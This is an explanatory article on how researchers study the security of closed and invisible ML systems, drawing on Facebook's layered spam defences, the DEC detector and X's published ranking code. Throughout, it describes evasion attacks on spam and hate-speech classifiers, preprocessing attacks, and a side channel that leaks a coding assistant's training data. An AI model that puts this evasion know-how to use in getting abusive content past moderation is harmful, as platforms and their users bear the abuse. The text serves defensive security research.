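# Closed and invisible machine learning systems: how researchers study the security of systems they cannot see into

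## Open, closed and invisible machine learning systems

A closed machine learning (ML) system is proprietary, and its users cannot inspect its code or components. An invisible ML system acts on what people do without making its operation apparent, so they may never learn that it made a decision. Most ML in commercial use is closed, invisible or both, so researchers who study its security work largely on systems they cannot see into.

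A researcher can safely assume that a large social network uses ML against spam, but has to guess at almost everything else about the system. The network may run one model or dozens. It may look mainly at the text of a post or mainly at the account that sent it, and it may delete spam or leave it up but show it to nobody. To test whether a trick would get past the network's detector, a researcher has to build a substitute detector, and the result may hold only for that substitute.

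The terms open, closed and invisible come from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by six researchers from two universities, Meta, Norton Research Group and the security company Robust Intelligence. A gradient measures how a model's output shifts when its input or settings change slightly, and many published attacks rely on it. The idea for the paper came out of a seminar on ML security at Dagstuhl in July 2022. In a talk the following February, Apruzzese and colleagues recalled that participants from industry kept saying that real attackers guess, and seemed untroubled by the very large literature on cleverer methods. They attribute part of this gap between researchers and industry to the fact that researchers mostly attack models, while criminals have to deal with systems.

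### The model and the system

An ML model is a function that a learning algorithm has fitted to training data. It takes a prepared input and returns a prediction. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, write it as y = f(x), and observe that most work on ML privacy treats this function as if it stood alone. Companies deploy more than f. Something has to turn a raw post, file or photograph into an input that the model accepts, and something has to turn the prediction into an action. With t for the preprocessing, f for the model or models and r for the response step, the whole system is

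S(x) = r(f(t(x))).

In a spam filter, x is the post. The preprocessing t might shrink the photograph to a fixed size and cut the text into short units. The model f returns a score, say 0.93. The response step r compares the score with a threshold, then publishes the post, deletes it or asks the author to solve a puzzle. An outsider supplies x and can at best observe S(x).

The formula is a simplification in two ways. First, some inputs never reach a model. Network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for signs of attack, typically compare it with known attack signatures first and handle the matches without any ML. Second, the output can depend on more than x. Debenedetti and colleagues include a query filter among a system's components. The filter works on the whole sequence of inputs and may reject one because of earlier inputs, including other people's. The formula therefore describes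 one input at one moment, with the history and the settings held fixed.

Any step in the system can be vulnerable. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack by Xiao and colleagues on image scaling, in which the attacker prepares an image that turns into a different one when the system resizes it. The model then labels the resized image correctly. The flaw is in the preprocessing step t, so testing the model f alone would not reveal it. Debenedetti and colleagues studied output filters that stop a language model from reproducing its training text word for word. Such a filter reacts to text from the training set, so an attacker who can detect when it intervenes can learn what the set contains. They used this to find the exact cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a closed coding assistant. The developers had added the filter to protect privacy, but it leaked more information than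 the model would have leaked without it.

Some attacks work even when every component does what its developers intended. Nassi and colleagues, whose work Apruzzese and colleagues also discuss, got real self-driving cars to stop for phantom human figures with no depth. The attack exploited the developers' sensible decision to tune the cars to give priority to anything with a human outline.

The extra components can also protect a weak model. A rule may block a post that f has misjudged, and preprocessing may erase the alteration on which an attack depends. Ignoring t makes an attack less efficient even when the attacker can query the system. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, 2023) found that attacks unaware of the preprocessing waste a large number of queries. A finding that f is vulnerable or secure therefore does not automatically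 apply to S.

### What people can inspect and what they can observe

Apruzzese and colleagues sort systems by the relationship between a system and its users. They call a system open if its source code is public. Their examples are OpenPilot, a driving system, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released. The definition covers only code. An open system's trained weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training) and training data may or may not be public, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants an exact copy.

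A closed system is proprietary, and its users cannot examine its source code or internal components. They can normally send it inputs and read its outputs. The system is unrestricted if anyone may use it freely, as with Google Translate, and restricted if use is subject to a condition such as a fee or a cap on the number of queries. Clarifai, which sells machine learning as a service, is an example of a restricted system.

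Both kinds give an answer to whoever supplied the input. Invisible systems may not. Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish between high-privilege users, such as developers and system administrators, who configure the system and control it, and low-privilege users, such as customers and employees, whose behaviour supplies its input. A network management system is a typical case. It analyses the traffic that employees generate, and its managers may use the output to block a suspicious machine, to reallocate bandwidth, or for nothing at all that day. An employee whose connection slows down may be experiencing the consequence of a decision, or a busy afternoon. Low-privilege users may not know

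- whether anything happened,
- when it happened,
- why it happened,
- what changed as a result.

A system is closed to a person who cannot inspect its internals, and invisible to a person who cannot observe its decisions. The two properties are independent, and both can differ from one person to another. Every system is open to its own developers, and an invisible system can be open or closed to the administrators who run it.

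| | Can observe the decision | Cannot reliably observe the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Can inspect the inside** | Somebody who runs OpenPilot | An employee whose traffic passes through an intrusion detector with public code |
| **Cannot inspect the inside** | A user of Google Translate | The author of a post that Facebook's spam detection has processed |

Where a company deploys its detector affects how much outsiders can learn about it. Google once built a phishing detector into its Chrome browser, so anyone with the browser had a copy. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) reports that researchers could submit as many web pages as they liked and read every verdict, which let them recover the detector's algorithm, its parameters and its most important features.

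The code was closed, but the verdicts were so easy to collect that the secrecy did not last. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing detector that does the same job on the security company's servers. To learn its verdict, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, load the phishing page and wait for the servers to recognise it and add it to a blocklist.

In that last case, a patient phisher with a subscription can eventually learn something, so invisibility is a matter of degree. Apruzzese and colleagues set no threshold of delay or ambiguity at which a closed system becomes invisible. The four unknowns are more useful than the label because one can count how many apply to any given user.

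### One spam post and three detectors

Suppose that somebody writes a post advertising counterfeit sunglasses, with a photograph and a link, and submits it to three sites.

The first site runs an open detector. Before posting anything, the author reads in the code that t shrinks the photograph, f is a neural network and r deletes whatever scores above 0.8. If the site has also released the trained weights, the author can run the post through a private copy, read off a score of 0.93 and see which step produced it. The site receives nothing during this test, so it cannot notice it. If the weights are secret, the author knows the design but must train a version of the model on other data, and that version may or may not score posts the same way.

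The detector on the second site is closed. The author submits the post and is told that the site has rejected it as spam, so the author now knows S(x) for this x. If the same post gets through without the link, the link probably mattered, but the author can't tell how. t may have extracted the address, f may have learned that such addresses go with spam, or r may include a list of forbidden domains. Researchers have the same problem. Pajola and Conti found that certain character changes made Google Translate produce wrong translations, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot determine whether the fault lay in the preprocessing or in the model. Where a site restricts use, each such comparison also costs money or uses up part of an allowance.

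The third site's detector is invisible. The post appears on the author's own page, the author receives no message, and by the next evening four people have viewed the post. Perhaps the system classified it as spam and hid it, either at once or after a reader complained. The reason could have been the photograph, the link, the age of the account or the thirty similar posts that the author sent that morning. The site may also have lowered the number of posts the account can make per hour without telling the author. Or the site may have done nothing, and few people were interested in the sunglasses. Posting again without the link would reveal little, because a second low count would have the same possible explanations. Facebook's spam defences put authors in a similar position. A blocked author typically cannot tell which layer of the system was responsible, and identical posts can draw different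 responses.

A small addition to the notation makes the contrast exact. The closed site returns S(x) itself. On the invisible site the author observes only

o = g(S(x), e),

where e stands for everything else that affects the outcome, such as other readers, other software and the passage of time, and g for the way these combine. Many different values of S(x) are compatible with the same o unless the author knows a great deal about e. Repetition helps only if e stays stable or varies in a way that averages out, and on a live social network the author controls neither.

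### Threat models, evasion and adversarial examples

Whether this ignorance protects a system depends on who is attacking it. Security researchers describe the attacker in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The sunglasses seller's goal is to get people to click. Knowledge covers what the seller knows about the training data, the features and the algorithm. Capabilities cover what the seller can do, such as open accounts, submit posts or tamper with the training data. The strategy is the plan for using that knowledge and those capabilities to reach the goal. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) states that nobody can properly judge the real-world risk of an attack without a threat model, because an attack works only if its assumptions about available information hold.

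Evasion means getting a malicious input past a detector. Much of the machine learning literature uses the word more narrowly, for errors that an attacker provokes in a model after training. Apruzzese and colleagues prefer to use it for the attacker's goal, which an attacker can also reach by corrupting the training data beforehand or avoiding the model altogether.

An adversarial example is one means to that end. Apruzzese and colleagues start with an input x whose true label is y, and add an alteration ε to get x′ = x + ε. The result is an adversarial example if its true label is still y and the model labels x correctly but x′ incorrectly. For instance, an altered advertisement for fake sunglasses is an adversarial example if it still advertises fake sunglasses but the model now labels it harmless. Researchers usually also want ε to be too small for a person to notice, which makes sense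 for photographs but much less for malware, where no person looks at the model's input.

The definition refers to a model, not a system. The seller may find an x′ that f misclassifies and still fail, because t undoes the alteration or r blocks the account for sending too many posts. The seller may also succeed without an adversarial example, by posting slowly from an old account that the system does not check. Showing that a spam classifier has adversarial examples is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to show that spammers can evade the network's defences.

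### Why "black-box" and "white-box" do not capture the distinction

Researchers had terms for attackers' knowledge long before 2022. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, a black-box attacker knows nothing, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. These terms are still standard, and Vassilev uses all three in a presentation on adversarial ML hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Closed systems resemble black boxes and open systems resemble white boxes, but the two sets of terms are not equivalent.

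One obstacle is that researchers do not agree on what "black-box" and related terms mean. Apruzzese and colleagues compared definitions from papers on evasion. In a 2019 paper, Co and colleagues defined a black-box attacker as having "no knowledge of the target model and no access to surrogate datasets", meaning similar data that could be used to build an imitation. A year later, Suya and colleagues gave their black-box attacker ready-made local models for the same task as the target. That attacker can practise on the local models before attacking the target, so comparing the two papers' success rates reveals little. Suya and colleagues also wrote, in one sentence, that their attacker has no access to the target model and that it has API access, which means it can send the model inputs through a programming interface.

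Later papers still differ on what a white-box attacker knows. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, while the definition in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, mentions only the network's architecture and parameters. *SoK: The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) extends the term to include preprocessing and defences.

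That last definition raises the question of what the box contains. Most authors include only the model f, although attackers deal with the whole system S. An attacker who knows every parameter of the model but nothing about the preprocessing is a white-box attacker by the usual definition, yet has only limited knowledge of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping the box terms and having authors state, for each component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero.

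Consistent definitions of "black-box" would still not separate attackers who can see a system's outputs from those who must infer them. Both *Divided We Fall* and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* describe a black-box attacker who supplies inputs and receives the corresponding outputs. That description fits a closed system such as Google Translate, but not an invisible one, whose outputs the attacker cannot see. Yet *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), on intrusion detection, also applies "black-box" to an attacker who may have to infer decisions from signs such as a delay in the system's response.

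Suya, the first author of the 2020 definition, later co-wrote *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya and Hong, 2023), which classifies attacks on image classifiers by how detailed the feedback is, whether the attacker can send queries interactively, and the quality and amount of auxiliary data the attacker holds. This classification is a clear improvement on the earlier definition, and an invisible system would rank near the bottom for detail of feedback. However, it does not cover how late the feedback arrives or whether the attacker can tell what caused it, which are the difficulties that distinguish the third spam detector from the second.

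The experiments have the same gap. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on ML attacks and defences, all from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Their table lists sixteen papers that tested a model or system in real-world use: nine on closed systems, six on open ones and one on both. None tested an invisible system. Nasr and colleagues came closest, with an attacker who has to alter live network traffic without knowing which packets will come next, but they built the target themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the gap to confidentiality agreements, which typically protect invisible systems and keep researchers from experimenting on them.

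## What companies have disclosed about their own systems

The best evidence of how closed and invisible systems work internally comes from people who work on them. Facebook employees have described several of the company's defences against spam and fake accounts. Microsoft researchers have written about deployed systems they examined with full access. X (formerly Twitter) has published part of its code.

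### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe Facebook's spam defences as a funnel with four layers: automation, access, activity and application. Each action, such as posting an image, enters the funnel together with the account that performed it. A spam post has to get past all four layers to reach readers.

The automation layer checks whether a program performed the action. It targets scripts, bots, browser extensions, emulators (programs that imitate another device) and similar tools. It covers both reading and posting, including by visitors who have not logged in, for whom Facebook has no account to examine. The layer is the company's main defence against bulk copying of pages by logged-out visitors. Many academic attacks depend on rapidly sending a classifier slightly different inputs and learning from its outputs,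 and the layer blocks this method too.

Posting requires an account or some other permission. At the access layer, Facebook checks whether the poster obtained that permission legitimately, and can examine the account itself. The layer targets people who use fake or hijacked accounts, fake advertiser accounts, or stolen access tokens, the digital keys that let software act on a user's behalf.

An attacker with a convincing account still has to use it, so the activity layer examines how the account interacts with the social graph (the network of links between users), what mix of actions it performs and how fast. A reviewer objected that a spammer who uploads an image is doing what millions of ordinary users do every day. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that a single spam post earns very little, because most people don't buy the advertised product, such as fake Ray-Bans. A professional therefore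 has to post in bulk, which does not look like ordinary use. A spammer who posts rarely and mimics a normal user may well get past this layer. The researchers consider this acceptable and expect such spammers to be rare, since the mimicry takes a lot of effort and each post earns so little.

Only the application layer evaluates the content. It contains models for particular kinds of prohibited material, such as nudity and hate speech, and deep learning is most useful here. The layer gives Facebook another chance to catch spam that the earlier layers missed. It also catches real people who break a rule from an ordinary account at an ordinary pace, which gives the first three layers no grounds to stop them. Apruzzese and colleagues said in their 2023 talk that few events reach this layer.

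Academic papers on evading spam detectors usually attack a content classifier of this last kind and treat it as the whole defence. That can greatly inflate the apparent success of an attack. If pᵢ is the probability that an attack passes layer i, given that it has passed the layers before it, its overall chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Suppose a researcher alters forbidden images so that 90% of them fool Facebook's content classifier, and a spammer posts them in bulk. If the first three layers of Facebook's system let through a hypothetical 50%, 60% and 70% of what reaches them, 19% of the images get to readers. Apruzzese and colleagues do not give the real pass rates, so an outsider cannot calculate an attack's success rate against the whole system from its success rate against the classifier.

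The 90% figure is closer to the truth for somebody with a genuine account who wants to post one forbidden picture. That person should pass the first three layers easily, leaving the content classifier as the main obstacle. The usual academic experiment therefore fits an ordinary user who breaks a rule better than it fits a professional spammer, although the ordinary user is much less likely to know how to compute an adversarial example.

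### What a blocked spammer can learn

The layers also affect one another. A fake-account detector in the access layer may flag an account as suspicious without enough certainty to block it. The activity layer can then lower that account's rate limit. A spammer who hits the lower limit may conclude that they posted too quickly, even though another account could have posted at the same speed without trouble. Slowing down would keep the spammer under the limit but would not remove the suspicion that lowered it.

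A separate response step, r in the notation for a whole system, uses the verdicts to choose an action. It can ban the user, remove the content, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software) or wait. A spammer can't reliably work out from any of these which layer was responsible. Signs of automation or a problem with the account may trigger a CAPTCHA, and a post may be removed because of its picture or its author. Waiting is the least informative response, because the spammer sees what a successful spammer would see.

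Several models and hand-written rules produce the verdicts, so many combinations of verdicts lead to the same action. Spammers therefore have to try many changes to learn which one to make next, and the automation layer is meant to stop this repeated testing.

### Deep Entity Classification

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) gives far more detail about a single detector than the funnel, which sketches a whole defence. The detector, DEC, looks for abusive accounts that Facebook's other detectors have missed, and it had been running for more than two years when the paper described it.

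DEC judges an account mainly by the company it keeps. Xu and colleagues call a property of a single entity, such as the age of an account or the size of a group, a direct feature. A deep feature summarises the direct features of the entities linked to an account. These can be friends, groups, photographs, devices or internet addresses. If N(u) is the set of linked entities of one type for account u, and xᵥ is a direct feature of one of them, a deep feature has the form

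D(u) = agg{xᵥ : v ∈ N(u)},

where agg is a summary such as the mean, the maximum, the variance or a percentile. For a category such as home country, DEC may use the share of the most common value or the number of different values. The step can be repeated, so that a feature describes friends of friends. DEC goes two steps out on average and computes more than 20,000 features for each account.

DEC aggregates data from an account's friends because spammers control their own accounts but not their friends' accounts. To save computing power, it draws at most 50 neighbours for any one feature. If the feature is a mean over 50 friends, a spammer who changes one friend's value moves the mean by only a fiftieth of that change. A spammer could respond by creating a ring of fake accounts that befriend one another. Xu and colleagues argue that an isolated ring is suspicious, while a ring with links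 to real users brings those users' data into the features. The spammer also doesn't know how a comparable group of genuine users behaves. The argument is plausible, but they did not report an experiment with such a ring.

DEC uses none of an account's own direct features. An experimental spam model had used the fact that a user had posted a link, and relied on it so heavily that it flagged almost everybody who posted links. Spammers could also have evaded it by putting the address inside a picture. Xu and colleagues give two examples of a photograph's features, its number of likes and a hash (a short code computed from the file). A carefully altered picture of sunglasses, which might fool a content classifier, should therefore make little difference to DEC.

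People can't supply enough labels to train such a model, because a reviewer has to weigh many signals before judging one account. Xu and colleagues divided the training into two stages.

1. A neural network learned from plentiful automated labels to recognise four kinds of abusive account: fake, compromised, spamming and scamming. The labels came from user reports, hand-written rules and the signatures of known attacks. They covered more than 30 million supposedly abusive accounts and 260 million supposedly benign ones. In spot checks by human reviewers, 90% to 95% of the automated labels were right.
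2. Xu and colleagues then discarded the network's final answers and kept the output of its last hidden layer, 32 numbers that summarise each account. A second model learned from these summaries and 240,000 human labels. It consisted of seven small decision trees, trained so that each improves on those before it.

They compared the result with a one-stage version of DEC and with a conventional model that uses only the account's own behaviour. In the table, precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive accounts that the model flags. The middle column gives the probability that the model ranks a random abusive account above a random benign one.

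| Model | Ranks the abusive account higher | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| DEC, one stage | 0.89 | 22% |
| DEC, two stages | 0.90 | 50% |

The test accounts were hard cases because they had already passed several of Facebook's earlier checks. Half were abusive and half benign, which is far from the mix on Facebook. If Xu and colleagues computed precision on that even split, precision at the same threshold would be much lower in use. With 5% of accounts abusive, about half of the flagged accounts would be benign. Facebook must then run DEC at a stricter threshold in production, because DEC's precision there never fell below 97% during the month they report.

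The headline result is a 27% reduction in abusive accounts, and its baseline is easy to misread. Reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day for a month and found that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. Xu and colleagues added the accounts that DEC alone had caught, which brought the figure to 5.2%. The reduction is

(5.2 − 3.8) / 5.2 ≈ 27%.

The comparison is therefore with Facebook running all its other detectors, and nearly three quarters of the abusive accounts that got past those detectors also got past DEC.

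Xu and colleagues inferred the 5.2% rather than observing it. They had to assume that no other detector would have caught the same accounts a little later, and that spammers would have opened just as many accounts without DEC. The second assumption is doubtful. A spammer who loses an account to DEC and opens another may be counted twice, but would have needed only one account without DEC, which would make the 27% too high. If DEC discouraged some spammers from trying at all, the 27% would be too low.

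Xu and colleagues explain that a controlled trial at Facebook can make a detector look better than it will after a full launch, because attackers lose too little from a test on a small group of users to bother changing their methods. They report no sign of attackers adapting to DEC, although Facebook had earlier seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours. Their evidence is one month of measurements and the absence of any reports of adaptation from people at Facebook.

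Some of DEC's engineering also makes it harder to study from outside. It draws a different random sample of neighbours at each check, so an account's score can change even when the account has not. It checks established accounts less often than new ones, which can delay a decision after the behaviour that prompted it. For some kinds of abuse, Facebook also leaves a random sample of detected accounts alone for a while to confirm that they go on to misbehave. A spammer in that sample would probably think they had evaded detection.

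### A gain without a baseline

*TIES* (Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner, 2019), another Facebook paper, describes a model that analyzes the sequence of interactions around an account or post, such as likes, comments, shares and friend requests. The paper reports tests on misinformation, fake engagement and unpaid advertising bills, but leaves out the most useful number.

For misinformation, Facebook's researchers used 130,000 posts, about a tenth of them misleading. A model that examined only text and images did better than one that examined who reacted to a post and how. A combination of the two beat the content model by 0.047 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and summarises precision and recall. An attacker who rewrites a post therefore controls only part of the combined model's input.

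For fake engagement, they added their model to an existing classifier with more than a thousand hand-built features and gained 0.011 on the same measure. They do not give the existing classifier's score, so the size of the improvement is unclear. A gain of 0.011 would be trivial from a starting score of 0.50, but from 0.98 it would close more than half of the gap to a perfect score. They also warn that they sampled good and bad accounts differently, so the test data did not reflect Facebook's real mix. The gains show that interaction data helps, but an outsider cannot use them to estimate how often fake accounts escape detection.

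### A study with full access

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes what a team of specialists in security, reliability and ML found when it attacked deployed systems with millions of users. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and they had full access to the systems, which belonged to their own organisation. The paper does not name the systems.

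Many of the weaknesses were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. In one pattern, a model failed to reject an invalid input, and the next model then received something its developers had not built it to handle. Attackers could use a hostile input to take over the whole system's output. Inputs that were merely strange made the system behave unpredictably, which revealed information that helped attackers search for a hostile one.

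Evtimov and colleagues also report that their attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's architecture, parameters and configuration. That knowledge was not enough to predict how the system would respond. The researchers recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, because an attacker who needs ten tries will probably fail if the system allows only three.

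In their vision systems, an object designed to fool a camera might succeed in one frame of video and fail in the next, so an attack that looks convincing in a still photograph may not last long enough to matter. They suggest treating such flickering predictions as a possible sign of attack.

Repairs were slow because some programs relied on a model's outputs following a particular pattern, and some stored outputs for later use. Engineers had to keep an old model running until its replacement had produced enough data, so known weaknesses could persist for long periods. Evtimov and colleagues found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and put separate defences around it, which would also make the surrounding code more important to attackers over time.

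This is unusually candid, since the flaws were in their own organisation's products. But they don't list the systems, the number of attempts or the success rates, so "seldom" could mean one time in five or one in five hundred.

### X's published ranking code

X has published code for its system as well as describing it, with the first release at the end of March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that a service called Home Mixer gathered candidate posts and an ML model scored them, before further steps accounted for factors such as blocked users and unsafe content. X's guide to the code, *the algorithm*, lists a component for visibility filters alongside the ranking models. Outsiders could see roughly where filtering happened, but Fortune described the models that much of the system depended on as undefined.

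The 2023 disclosure was out of date in less than three years. In January 2026 X published a new one, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). PPC Land also reported that the new ranking system used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, instead of the hand-written rules of 2023. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called both versions "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and doubted that anyone could use them for an audit.

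A release in August 2026 added filters, model settings and details of the core ranking system, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Global Dating Insights reported that it was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous release and that some parts can run outside the company.

This release included part of a detector for coordinated spam in replies. Independent coverage of it is thin, and the closest readings come from a personal blog. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital explains that the detector can attach a safety label to a reply, which may limit its reach. Another onyxdigital post describes how a language model proposes a group of suspicious replies and ordinary code then applies fixed checks. For example, the code discards the result if the model flagged only one post, or if the person who started the thread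 has already answered the suspected account. These checks protect genuine conversations when the model is wrong, but they also mean that a reply the model flagged can still go unlabelled.

X withheld the language model's instructions. A comment in the code reads "prompts are excluded to reduce gameability of the system". *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release, also lists as missing some rule files, the ranking model's live weights, and several severity cutoffs that X had replaced with the dummy value 9.99. X released a smaller ranking model than the one it uses, according to documentation that onyxdigital quotes. A researcher could therefore test the fixed checks directly, but would have to guess the prompt and any blanked-out cutoffs.

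The code also helps explain why a post's reach is a poor guide to what happened to it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the published pipeline, notes that visibility checks come after ranking, so a post can score well and still not appear. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, partly to allow for removals.

X paired the August release with a pilot tool that lets users with eligible accounts see whether its ranking systems have affected their posts or account. In principle, this would make an invisible system partly visible to the people it affects. However, onyxdigital found a path in the code by which X can demote an account without attaching the label that the tool displays, so an empty result would not prove that X had left the account alone.

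Engadget describes X as the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation algorithm. Disclosures about other kinds of service tend to cover a single component, such as the model Google uses to sort Gmail attachments by file type. As onyxdigital reads it, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, and a general description and error indicators for automated moderation, but not the full algorithm. On that reading, European law does not require a release like X's.

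### How much weight the disclosures can bear

Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding details about their systems. Apruzzese and colleagues mention users' privacy and the risk of giving attackers a complete view of a system. Evtimov and colleagues add that anyone with a neural network's structure and weights can compute adversarial examples far more efficiently than someone who can only send queries. Omissions stop outsiders from finding out whether a system is weak, but given these reasons, they are not evidence that a company is hiding a weak system.

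Companies also choose which systems to write about. Facebook published a paper on a detector that removed hundreds of millions of accounts. If spammers had defeated another of its detectors in a week, the company would have had good reason not to publish a paper on that one. The published descriptions are not all independent either. David Freeman was an author of both the DEC paper and the description of the four layers, so their agreement about Facebook is weaker evidence than it seems.

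The claims about structure deserve more trust than the claims about performance. Insiders at Facebook and Microsoft describe models embedded in rules and other code, the published part of X's spam detector has the same form, and staff at the security company Sophos draw a similar contrast between their malware detector and the ones in research papers. Microsoft's researchers had no obvious reason to invent flaws in the code that joins their models, though a company might exaggerate the complexity of its defences to discourage attackers. The performance figures have much less support. Facebook's staff chose the data, labelled the accounts and calculated the 27%, and nobody outside can repeat the work without Facebook's social graph.

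A researcher can therefore use these disclosures to reject an unrealistic design, such as a social network protected by a single content classifier that reveals its decisions, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often an attack would succeed. They also go out of date quickly. Xu and colleagues were already experimenting with graph neural networks, another type of model, when they published their 2021 paper, so a faithful copy of DEC built today might imitate a detector that Facebook no longer uses.

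## Models that researchers build by guessing at the real system

These companies seldom disclose enough about their systems for outside researchers to copy them, so researchers usually build a stand-in model from public data and attack that instead. Academic detectors of spam and hate speech on Twitter often serve as stand-ins. Researchers can attack them without permission and query them as often as they like. But each decision in building a detector is a guess about Twitter's own system, and some of these guesses matter much more than others.

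### How researchers build a stand-in

A researcher building such a model must first guess what the hidden system does. Twitter could look for spammers and close their accounts, or it could judge every tweet separately. Madisetty and Desarkar (2018), in *A Neural Network-Based Ensemble Approach for Spam Detection in Twitter*, chose to judge tweets because a spammer who loses an account can open another. That is a sensible reason to design a detector this way, but it isn't evidence that Twitter did so, and Twitter may well have done both. Outsiders did know that Twitter had its own tool for blocking spam tweets, BotMaker, which Gupta, Jamal and Madisetty (2018) mention, but knowing the tool's name doesn't help researchers rebuild it.

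Madisetty and Desarkar wanted to build a better detector, not to imitate Twitter, and reported that theirs beat existing methods. A detector like this becomes a stand-in when someone attacks it and draws conclusions about the platform.

Next, the builder needs examples of spam and genuine tweets. Madisetty and Desarkar used two datasets, one with equal numbers of each and one without, and they cite an estimate that nearly 3% of all tweets were spam. The even split raises the same problem as in DEC's test data. Genuine tweets are so much more common that a platform would need a stricter threshold for flagging spam, which lets more borderline spam through. A stand-in with a threshold tuned on balanced data can make an attack look harder than it is.

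Public data can mislead in other ways. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that each had at least three of ten common faults, such as unrepresentative samples and unreliable labels. In a fifth of the papers, a model could learn a quirk of the dataset instead of the task. For example, if most of the attacks in an intrusion dataset come from one part of the network, a model may just learn those addresses. An attacker can fool such a stand-in by removing the quirk, but this won't fool a detector that learned from other data.

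For hate speech, the choice of data seems to matter more than the choice of model. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) compared published detectors across several datasets and found that the features that indicated hate speech varied from one dataset to another, while the model architecture made little difference. The detectors also tended to classify merely offensive language as hate speech. A platform that tolerates rudeness needs a detector that separates the two, and a stand-in model trained on someone else's definition of hate speech has learned a different boundary. For an outsider building a stand-in, guessing the target's training data correctly is probably more important than guessing its architecture.

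The builder also has to choose features. Madisetty and Desarkar's detector uses nine facts about the account, such as its age, whether Twitter has verified it, and a reputation score,

R = followers / (followers + friends),

where friends are the accounts that the user follows. An account with 50 followers that follows 950 others scores 0.05, and spammers tend to score lower than ordinary users. Facebook's engineers made the opposite choice for DEC and left out an account's own direct features. Both choices are defensible, and an outsider has no obvious way to tell which one a platform has made.

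The design of the model is the last big guess. Madisetty and Desarkar combined five convolutional networks (neural networks that pick out short patterns, here in sequences of words) with a sixth model for features of the account and the text. Another small network turns the six outputs into a final classification. They chose a combination because combinations often perform better than single models, and they cite the winners of data science competitions as examples. That justifies their choice but gives no reason to think Twitter made the same one. By their figures, Twitter had to handle 500 million tweets a day, and competition winners don't have to pay for computing on that scale.

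### From the stand-in to the real target

Once researchers have built the model, they can attack it. *HateVersarial* (Grolman, Binyamini and colleagues, 2022) attacks models that identify hateful users, using the public Hateful Users on Twitter dataset. Its method looks for the smallest number of changeable features that will reverse the model's classification. It can hide a hateful user, or make an innocent user look hateful so that the platform closes the account. The attack succeeded 88% of the time with full knowledge of the model and 75% of the time with no knowledge of it.

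The 75% figure comes from an experiment in which the attacker did not know the model used for a public dataset. A spammer attacking Twitter would know far less, including which features the company uses, so the figure does not measure a spammer's chance of success there. The gap between 75% and 88% is also an unreliable measure of how much knowledge helps an attacker. According to a second-hand account in *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting Adversarial Cyberbullying and Hate Speech* (2024), the older attack that Grolman and colleagues used for comparison reached 60% without knowledge of the model and only 52% with it. More knowledge should not make an attack worse, so the two conditions may not be directly comparable.

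Researchers also guess how attackers behave, but they can replace this guess with evidence. *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* (2022) asked people which words in a post they would disguise, then tested 12 kinds of disguise on four datasets. Disguising the words that participants chose did almost as much damage as an attack with full knowledge of the model. Using people's choices makes the simulated attacker more realistic, but the targets were still academic detectors.

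Some researchers then try the attack on a real service. *All You Need Is "Love"* showed that a combination of typing errors, altered word boundaries and harmless extra words also worked against Google Perspective, a commercial detector. Without this step, the claim about the real target depends on how closely the stand-in resembles it. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier work that attacks transfer better when the two models are more alike in training data, behaviour and architecture. A researcher can at least compare the stand-in's behaviour with a closed system's by sending both the same inputs, but an outsider can't reliably check any of the three for an invisible system.

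### Four assumptions about the platform

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most papers on evading social-network spam detectors share four assumptions:

- a single classifier makes the decision,
- it looks only at content,
- it either blocks a post or allows it,
- the author can readily see the result.

Their examples of this literature include a 2019 survey by Imam and Vassilakis of attacks on Twitter spam detectors. They also cite two papers that fit the description less well. Madisetty and Desarkar's detector combined six models and included account features, and *HateVersarial*, by Grolman and colleagues, attacked detectors of users, not of posts. So the criticism is too broad on the first two points, at least for these papers. It is stronger on the other two, because even an elaborate academic detector usually outputs a label that the researcher can see immediately.

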